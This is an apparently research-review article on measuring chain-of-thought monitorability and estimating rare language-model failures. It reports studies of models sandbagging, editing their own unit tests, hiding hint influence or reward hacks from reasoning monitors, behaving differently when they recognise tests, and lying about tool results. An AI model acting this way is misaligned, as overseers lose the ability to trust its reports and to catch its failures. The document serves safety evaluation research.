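Intervention evaluations have no label for individual answers. Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint clearly had an effect, but some of the B answers would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which. Write $p_0$ for the rate without the hint and $p_1$ for the rate with it. The smallest share of B answers that the hint must have caused is

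$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.5} = 60\%$$

The evaluation gives the monitor a perfect recall score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 60% of the B answers, no matter which ones. This is generous, because the hint may have influenced more than 60% of them.

The calculation goes wrong when the hint has no real effect. OpenAI estimated each rate from 30 answers and kept every problem on which the hint appeared to raise the rate. Suppose the model picks B half the time with or without the hint. By chance, it might pick B 13 times without the hint and 17 times with it. A gap at least that large in the same direction occurs about 18% of the time. $R$ is then 4/17, or 24%. The evaluation therefore counts the hint as having influenced 24% of the B answers, and a monitor that correctly finds no influence gets zero for recall.

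In an OpenAI evaluation of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the monitorability score seemed to fall late in a training run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) traced the fall to noise. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of its remaining wrong answers weren't the ones the hint had suggested. A reader could have taken the fall as a sign that the model was learning to hide its reasoning.

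Requiring a large apparent effect isn't enough to fix the problem, because luck has exaggerated the effect in a disproportionate share of the cases that pass. Guan and colleagues therefore split the answers at random. They use 60% to decide whether the effect is clearly above zero and the other 40% to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. From about step 600 of the training run onwards, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems passed this filter, so OpenAI's rules required it to report no score.

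The stricter filter also discards real effects. With 18 answers in each half of the comparison and rates near 50%, a hint has to change the observed rate by about 30 percentage points to pass the filter. The corrected score therefore mostly leaves out weaker effects, which may be harder for a monitor to notice.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found other problems with the suite. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that intervention evaluations generally can't measure the true negative rate. A model might treat a hint in favour of B as suspicious and become more likely to choose C. A monitor that reported the hint's influence would be right, but the evaluation could count this as a false positive because the model didn't choose B. Bürger and colleagues therefore report only the recall part of the score.

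The labels in outcome-property evaluations can be wrong too. Some of OpenAI's coding tasks set a limit on length or running time that should be impossible to meet without cheating, so a run that passes all the tests counts as cheating. But a capable model may find an honest solution that meets the limit. The evaluation then mislabels that run, and a monitor that correctly finds no cheating is scored as wrong.

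### What the answer leaves out

Young's study shows how much a monitor can miss when it reads only the final answer. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints to 12 open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read. In one kind of hint, a professor recommended the wrong option. In another, the prompt claimed that someone had obtained the answer key through unauthorised access. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

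| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) | 9,222 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) | 1,284 |
| Total | 3,450 | 7,056 | 10,506 |

The 55.4% is a share of all cases. Among the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it 63% of the time. A monitor that read only answers would have missed those omissions and the 1,236 cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, or 67% of all cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed 12%.

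Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The kind of hint also mattered. The models mentioned a professor's recommendation in both their reasoning and their answer 59% of the time, but they mentioned hints from a stolen answer key or a similar source only in their reasoning 63% of the time. A monitor that reads only answers may therefore do worst on the influences a developer would most want to know about.

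Many of these omissions were less sinister than they seem from the totals. In most of the cases that Young examined from the models with the highest rates, the answer was a single letter. Step-3.5-Flash, for instance, worked out from the anatomy of the lungs that option A was correct, decided to follow the answer key instead, and replied "C". That reply gives no explanation at all, so it doesn't conceal the answer key in particular. A developer could reduce such misses by asking the model for its reasons.

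Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't always help, though. DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, along with a hint pointing to option D. Its reasoning included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. It chose D and told the user that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in its reasoning. A monitor with access only to the answer would have had a plausible medical explanation and no sign of a hint.

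The exact percentages depend on a crude measure of influence. Young counted a case as influenced whenever the model chose the hinted wrong option, without checking what it would have chosen with no hint. On a question with four options, a model that would have been wrong anyway and picks among the wrong options at random will choose the hinted one a third of the time. The hint may therefore have had no influence in some of the 1,236 cases where the model didn't mention it.

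The keyword search probably also exaggerates the difference between the channels. The keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of tokens of ordinary reasoning but not in a one-letter answer. A model may also repeat the hint without using it. In related work, Young found that the choice of classifier alone could change such results by up to 30 percentage points. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the opposite pattern, with the hint only in the answer, occurred in just 48 cases.

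### What the reasoning leaves out

Reading the chain of thought takes more resources than the alternative in all these comparisons, but it is also an approximation, because the chain of thought may not reflect what caused the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tested this by giving seven reasoning models the same influence in two forms. In the *implicit* form, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing, while in the *explicit* form, it told the model to act on the detail and hide having done so.

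For example, a model might choose between two airlines after the user remarks that one has been criticised for how it treats workers. The researchers first recorded which airline the model chose without the remark, then made the remark about that airline. They did something similar with ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing, and with the choice of a software library. In a fourth setting, the model saw example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position, then had to answer a very hard question.

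A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning. Its task was easier than a real monitor's, because the researchers told it exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often it detected the influence when the model's behaviour had changed.

| Setting | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with advice to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
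| Position of the correct answer | 60% | about 19% | not tested |
| Choice of software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

When the influence was implicit, detection fell by 46 percentage points for everyday choices, 41 for answer positions and 11 for ratings, and hardly changed for software libraries. For answer positions, the monitor detected 75% of the changes in Grok 3 Mini but an average of only 5% in the other six models.

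In the explicit version, a model tends to discuss the instruction it received, even when the instruction is to keep quiet, and the monitor counts a remark that the user wants a certain option as a detection. A passing detail can change the answer without being mentioned. The reasoning then often gives only ordinary grounds, such as price and timing. The model may have been right to consider how an airline treats its workers, but a reader can't tell from its reasoning that it considered this.

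This matters for interpreting earlier tests, most of which gave the model an instruction or incentive to hide something. OpenAI's suite contains both kinds of influence, but on different tasks, so we can't tell from its results how much the form of the influence matters. On the implicit versions, the monitor's score on the same g-mean squared metric was 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for answer positions and 0.81 for software libraries. A monitor with 16% recall and no false alarms would score 0.16, so the two lowest scores don't mean that the monitor did worse than guessing.

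The last column of the table shows the effect of system prompts that a developer might write in good faith. One was an instruction to base the analysis on practical factors such as price and convenience, not on background details. The models changed their choices almost as often as before, but the monitor detected only 5% of the changes. The instruction mostly changed what the models wrote about their decisions, so a developer who checked the reasoning would probably have concluded that it had worked.

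In many of the missed cases in the rating tasks, the reasoning mentioned the detail and explicitly dismissed it, but the ratings still shifted. A monitor that accepts the dismissal will report no influence. Detecting the influence requires comparing these ratings with ratings given without the detail, which a monitor in daily use doesn't have.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

One explanation for these misses is that the models didn't need to reason. If a model can choose an airline immediately, the text it writes first may only justify a choice it has already made. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes reliable when the task is too hard to solve without a chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues tested this on hard tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They used four models with up to 31 billion parameters, and most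 of the results below come from Qwen3-8B. The test for each fact had four steps:

1. Make the model answer at once, and keep only the cases in which the probability of the correct diagnosis is below 1%. The model can't have known these answers before it reasoned.
2. Let it reason about the same case 1,000 times with the fact in the prompt and 1,000 times without it.
3. Use the difference in accuracy to calculate $R$, the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced.
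4. Have an AI judge read the reasoning and decide how often the model actually used the fact, as opposed to merely repeating it.

The fourth step matters because models often begin by copying out all the information they have about the patient. A keyword search like Young's would count this copying as an acknowledgement.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note that doctors had queried thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason for the diagnosis. The researchers read ten chains of thought for each failure they found, and agreed with the judge every time that the reasoning had not given the fact as a reason.

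The model might have used its chain of thought only for other parts of the problem, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. They added the missing fact to the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged and made the model answer. The fact had only about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine note had about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning without being mentioned there, and nobody knows yet how this happens.

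These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that necessary reasoning is safe to monitor. They don't show that a model could carry out a long plan without writing any of it down. A patient's sex can affect many small judgements without the model having to mention it, whereas a plan to sabotage a program may take many steps that depend on each other. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the monitored behaviour requires enough consecutive reasoning steps, but they did not test this.

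The study of implicit influences offers some support for that idea. It replaced a single remark about an airline with a chain of facts. The airline belonged to one company, which hired another that had broken labour law. The model had to connect these facts before they could affect its choice. For the everyday choices that could be rewritten this way, the share of changes the monitor detected rose from 12% to 51%, because the connections now appeared in the reasoning.

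Chains of six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15 because they could connect shorter chains without writing anything. If this trend continues, more capable models will be able to do more of their reasoning without producing text that a monitor could check. In the library setting, the rewritten version made almost no difference because detection was already high.

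Experiments like these can't replace the monitor. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on high-end GPUs, and their results apply only to a collection of answers as a whole. If a fact influenced at least 19% of the answers, the experiment doesn't identify which ones. A company with one suspicious transcript would still have to rely on reading it. The tasks were also harmless, and a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis. A model could get a perfect score by claiming every fact influenced it, which would make its reasoning less useful.

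### When training reaches the reasoning

Developers can make the reasoning less informative without meaning to. If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, an obvious response is to penalise such plans during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model that could edit its own unit tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to the tests. This check doesn't use the reasoning, so it would still work if the model stopped mentioning its hacks.

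Without the penalty, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all the cheating late in training, because the model wrote about it openly. With the penalty, the model at first solved more problems and cheated no more often than before. After further training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning looked harmless. The monitor's alarms would have fallen in either case, so the researchers couldn't have used them to tell when the improvement stopped being real.

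Baker and colleagues raise a milder version of the same worry about ordinary use. When a monitor flags a hack, developers fix the environment that allowed it. Hacks that the model never mentions remain possible, so training might favour them over time. The researchers had found no evidence of this effect, and OpenAI's later tests are mildly reassuring. Over two large training runs, the chain of thought did not become meaningfully harder to monitor, and in the early steps it became easier.

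Google once applied such a penalty by accident. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the chain of thought. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

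In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

The figures show how the number of alarms can fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, and that the total grew in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions:

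| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The number of hacks rose by 26%, but a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have reported about 10% fewer at the end, because its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A simpler monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement. The evidence of the increase was in the solutions, which an action-only monitor can read.

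## What a small number of tests can rule out

Even a monitor with perfect recall can only catch failures that occur while it is running. Developers usually test a model a few hundred or a few thousand times before release, and users may then send it millions of requests a day. The reference measurement would be to run the model at the scale of real use and check every answer. Few developers have the resources for that, so they test a small sample and treat the absence of failures as evidence of safety. The model may still have harmful behaviours that are too rare to appear in the sample.

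### The limit after zero failures

Suppose a model fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. The chance that $n$ tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

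After 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%. A model that failed more often than that would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. (This is not quite a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.)

| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
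| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. At 10 million uses a day, it would occur about 100 times a day. A developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that failures grow in proportion to use, so two models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in how many failures their users see.

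The limit also assumes that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, like the action-only monitor in OpenAI's study of reward hacking, the limit rises to $3/(0.6n)$. Three hundred runs without an alarm are then consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.7%.

### What one answer per prompt hides

Many safety tests give a model each prompt once and record whether it refused. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much difference this makes. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around safety training. For each request, they took one *greedy* answer, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token, and then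 sampled 10,000 answers with normal randomness. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed.

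The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge must wrongly flag fewer of Olmo's answers than that, since Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, but it could wrongly flag more of another model's. The share of harmful answers per request is a safer measure, because a few false alarms hardly change it unless the true rate is tiny.

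Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also found that a single answer per prompt underestimates harmful behaviour. They concluded that about three answers reveal most of what a practical test can observe. But they never sampled more than five answers per prompt, and they used small models and simple rules to label the answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 1,000 times, five samples have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Over one to five samples, the number of failures found levels off once the test has caught the prompts that fail often, because rare failures add too little to notice.

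### Ten samples from each of 100 prompts

A developer might sample ten answers to each of 100 prompts and report 1,000 clean tests. The $3/n$ rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but it assumes independent tests, and answers to the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose one prompt in 100 makes the model fail half the time and the others never do, so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. There is a 37% chance that the developer's 100 prompts include no bad ones, in which case sampling more answers to them won't reveal the problem. With 1,000 different prompts and one answer to each, the chance of missing the problem is only 0.7%.

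Statisticians often describe this with an *effective sample size*. Write $N$ for the total number of answers, $m$ for the number per prompt, and $\rho$ for the correlation between two answers to the same prompt:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In this example $\rho$ is about 0.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 180 independent tests, and the limit is 1.6% instead of 0.3%. But $\rho$ can't be estimated from a result with no failures, because it depends on how the failures are distributed. Counting only the prompts is more cautious and gives a limit of 3%.

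The wording of a prompt seems to matter a great deal in Angell and colleagues' data. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The typical change was smaller. But 10,000 samples of the original wording would have had a 99% chance of containing no harmful answers, while ten samples of the worst rewording would have had an 88% chance of containing at least one.

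Spreading a fixed number of answers over more prompts never lowers the chance of catching a failure, provided the prompts are drawn independently from the same source. Sampling one prompt repeatedly is useful for learning how a model handles that prompt. But related prompts may pass or fail together, such as a hundred written from one template or a hundred coding tasks that share a faulty test environment.

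The limit of $3/n$ applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the tests, so running more tests doesn't help with a kind of input that they leave out. Suppose 1% of real requests include very long documents, the model fails on one in 100 of those, and all the test prompts are short. At 10 million requests a day, the model will fail on 1,000 of the long ones each day, even if it has passed a million tests on short prompts.

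### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Several methods try to estimate how often rare behaviors occur without running enough tests to measure this directly. Each uses an assumption in place of some of the missing samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) assumes that the pattern among the most dangerous queries in a small test continues in a larger one.

They begin by measuring each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. This gives useful information even when no answer in the test was actually bad, because a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is closer to causing trouble than one with 1 in a billion. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and write $S(\psi)$ for the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies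 maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time:

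| Number of queries | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% |

Small errors in the measured part grow quickly in the forecast. If the second value had been $10^{-4.5}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

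To check the straight-line method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

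The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the side of caution more often.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. This probability takes a single run of the model to compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a keyword, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the lowest nonzero probability that 500 samples can show is 0.2%, so there was much less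 room for large errors.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay straight as far as the forecast extends, which it doesn't for many common distributions, including the bell curve. The test must also include the kinds of query that will score highest after release. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a style of argument that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries will contain none of these about 90% of the time, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. The ten highest test scores can still lie on a perfect line, but they come from other kinds of query, so the forecast will be far too low. This is a silent miss, since a developer can't check from the test scores whether the line will stay straight beyond them.

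Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not test what happens when the kinds of queries change. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a single day with 10 million uses already covers four orders of magnitude. The researchers think the method could extend further with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be true, but their tests don't establish it.

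### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues' solution to the cost of 10,000 samples per request is *importance sampling*. They make a version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version produces answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the estimated rate for the original model is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

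where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, and the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer 10% of the time. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as only 1/10,000 of an answer, because the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write it. The estimate is $50 \times 0.0001 / 500$, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

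The researchers make the unsafe version by weakening the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. They can also blend this version's token probabilities with the original model's, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. An automatic search on 10% of the requests chooses the settings. All this requires access to the model's weights.

With 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, most estimates agreed well with the rates measured by brute force from 10,000 samples of the original. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rare.

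The brute-force reference is weak for the rarest behaviours. A measured rate of 1 in 1,000 is based on only ten harmful answers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The comparison also excluded every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size will contain a harmful answer only about 10% of the time, and when it does, the measured rate will be at least ten times too high. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates such as 5 in a trillion, which the paper reports for one request to Phi-4.

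Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose the original model has two ways of failing, one at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and another at 9 in 100,000. The unsafe version fails in the first way 10% of the time and in the second only once in a million. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true total. About once in 2,000 runs, the second kind will appear and push the estimate up to 18%. These rare high estimates make the average correct. The samples from a typical run wouldn't reveal the problem, because the failures would all have similar weights and the estimate would look very precise.

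Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the reworded requests to evaluation and 70% to the test. If they assigned each rewording separately, as their description suggests, nearly every unseen request had a close paraphrase in the evaluation set, so the result is weak evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for new kinds of request.

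### A billion answers as the reference

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) built a much stronger reference by sampling 50 million short answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts, one billion in total, from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Simple text searches labelled each answer for seven behaviours, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers still appears about 500 times in 50 million, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 5%.

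The benchmark contains 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, and the behaviours occur at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. It mainly tests whether a *sampler*, such as Angell and colleagues' unsafe version, produces realistic examples of a behaviour. The researchers also used 960 answers from each sampler to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, using importance sampling.

Estimates from the best samplers that only added a system prompt were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90, and a larger search for prompts didn't help much. The most accurate method, fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour, was typically off by a factor of four. But building that sampler took about 4 million runs of the model, most of them to find the examples. Counting the examples among those runs would have given the rate to within about 20%, even for a behaviour as rare as 1 in 100,000. The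 sampler was therefore worse than counting for estimating the rate, though it may still be useful for producing many more examples to study.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The number of answers needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

$$\frac{e^{D}}{\text{hit rate}}$$

where the hit rate is the share of the sampler's answers that show the behaviour, and $D$ is a KL divergence that measures how badly the sampler covers the real examples. Of the 4,968 samplers that showed the behaviour often enough to qualify, 1,394 needed fewer than the 960 answers they had. Their median estimate was only 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the rate, and the ones that needed the most answers had the largest underestimates. In one swearing task, a prompt-based sampler had a divergence of about 25, so an accurate estimate would have taken roughly 80 billion answers.

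A developer can't easily tell which group their own sampler belongs to. Measuring $D$ requires real examples of the behaviour, and the method is meant to avoid the need to find them. A high hit rate isn't reassuring, because a sampler can produce one kind of failure often and never produce another.

Angell and colleagues used steering, which worked for some behaviours but not others. Across 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour, it always reached the required hit rate of 10% for swearing, Chinese characters, repeated words and long dashes. It never reached that rate for mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins or sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Rarity doesn't explain the difference, since both groups included rare and common cases. Angell and colleagues' good results therefore may not carry over to behaviours for which nobody has found a reliable steering direction. Developers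 can at least see when steering fails, because the sampler hardly ever shows the behaviour.

Xun and colleagues deliberately made the problem easy by using short answers and behaviours that a text search can recognise. When they tried two harmful behaviours in answers of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse, partly because the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. An agent's transcript can be far longer, so estimating how often agents sabotage their work will probably be even harder.

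### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another approach splits a rare event into several more common ones. To estimate a rate of one in a million, a researcher can define six levels of severity such that about a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next. They sample ordinary cases, keep the most severe tenth, make small changes to these to generate more cases at that level, and repeat. The estimate is the product of the six shares, $0.1^6$. This method requires a score that rises gradually towards the bad behaviour, and there is no such score if an agent either attacks a website or doesn't.

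Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to the activations of models with one to four layers, for events with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They compared it with two kinds of earlier method. Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that triggered the event, so it estimated the rate as exactly zero. A method that splits activations into two parts and recombines them in new pairs avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, because it wrongly treats the parts as independent.

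The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. The splitting method generally had the smaller bias, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates. Someone deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer overestimates, since a false alarm will at least lead to another check.

An estimate of zero is particularly misleading because it looks like a test that found no problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used brute-force sampling to estimate the rate of one event at about 9 in 100,000. A method that repeatedly discards and duplicates partly written answers returned zero in 7.5% of runs. Its average estimate was 70% too high, so a few very high estimates must have outweighed the low ones. Several runs with different random seeds would expose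 this kind of instability, but not an error that all the runs share.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) made the method work without access to a model's internals. The researchers turn random numbers into prompts and look for ones that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, which takes as few as 200 evaluations. This gives a precise rate for prompts that no user is likely to write. They say it isn't an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and the rates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts.

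### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which instead starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to a random sample of all real traffic, flagged or not.

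They tested this on several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
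| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7.

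Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well because the behaviours differ so much in frequency. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply copies GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation did not beat that simple forecast overall in the planned comparison. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and behaviours that change this much are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

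The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, which had suggested that the problem had nearly disappeared. At 10 million replies a day, a developer would have expected 170 cases a day and got about 3,500.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation. The rates of each behaviour should have matched the real ones, but they didn't for the behaviours with the largest errors, so most of those errors came from differences between the test system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can't run this check on a new model until after its release, but running it on the previous model would show beforehand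 which behaviours the test system reproduces badly.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a search result or a file may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original transcript, the code and records of past tool calls, an AI judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

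Using real conversations also makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two related measures, the simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a very large traditional evaluation underestimates how often it misbehaves in real use.

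The comparison after release can also miss errors, because the forecast and the real rate come from the same grader. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both places, the forecast can look perfect even though half the fabrications go undetected. The simulation also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, since the main study left out business customers, developers who use the models in their own software, and conversations with attached files. Old conversations also can't show what users will ask once a new model can do more.

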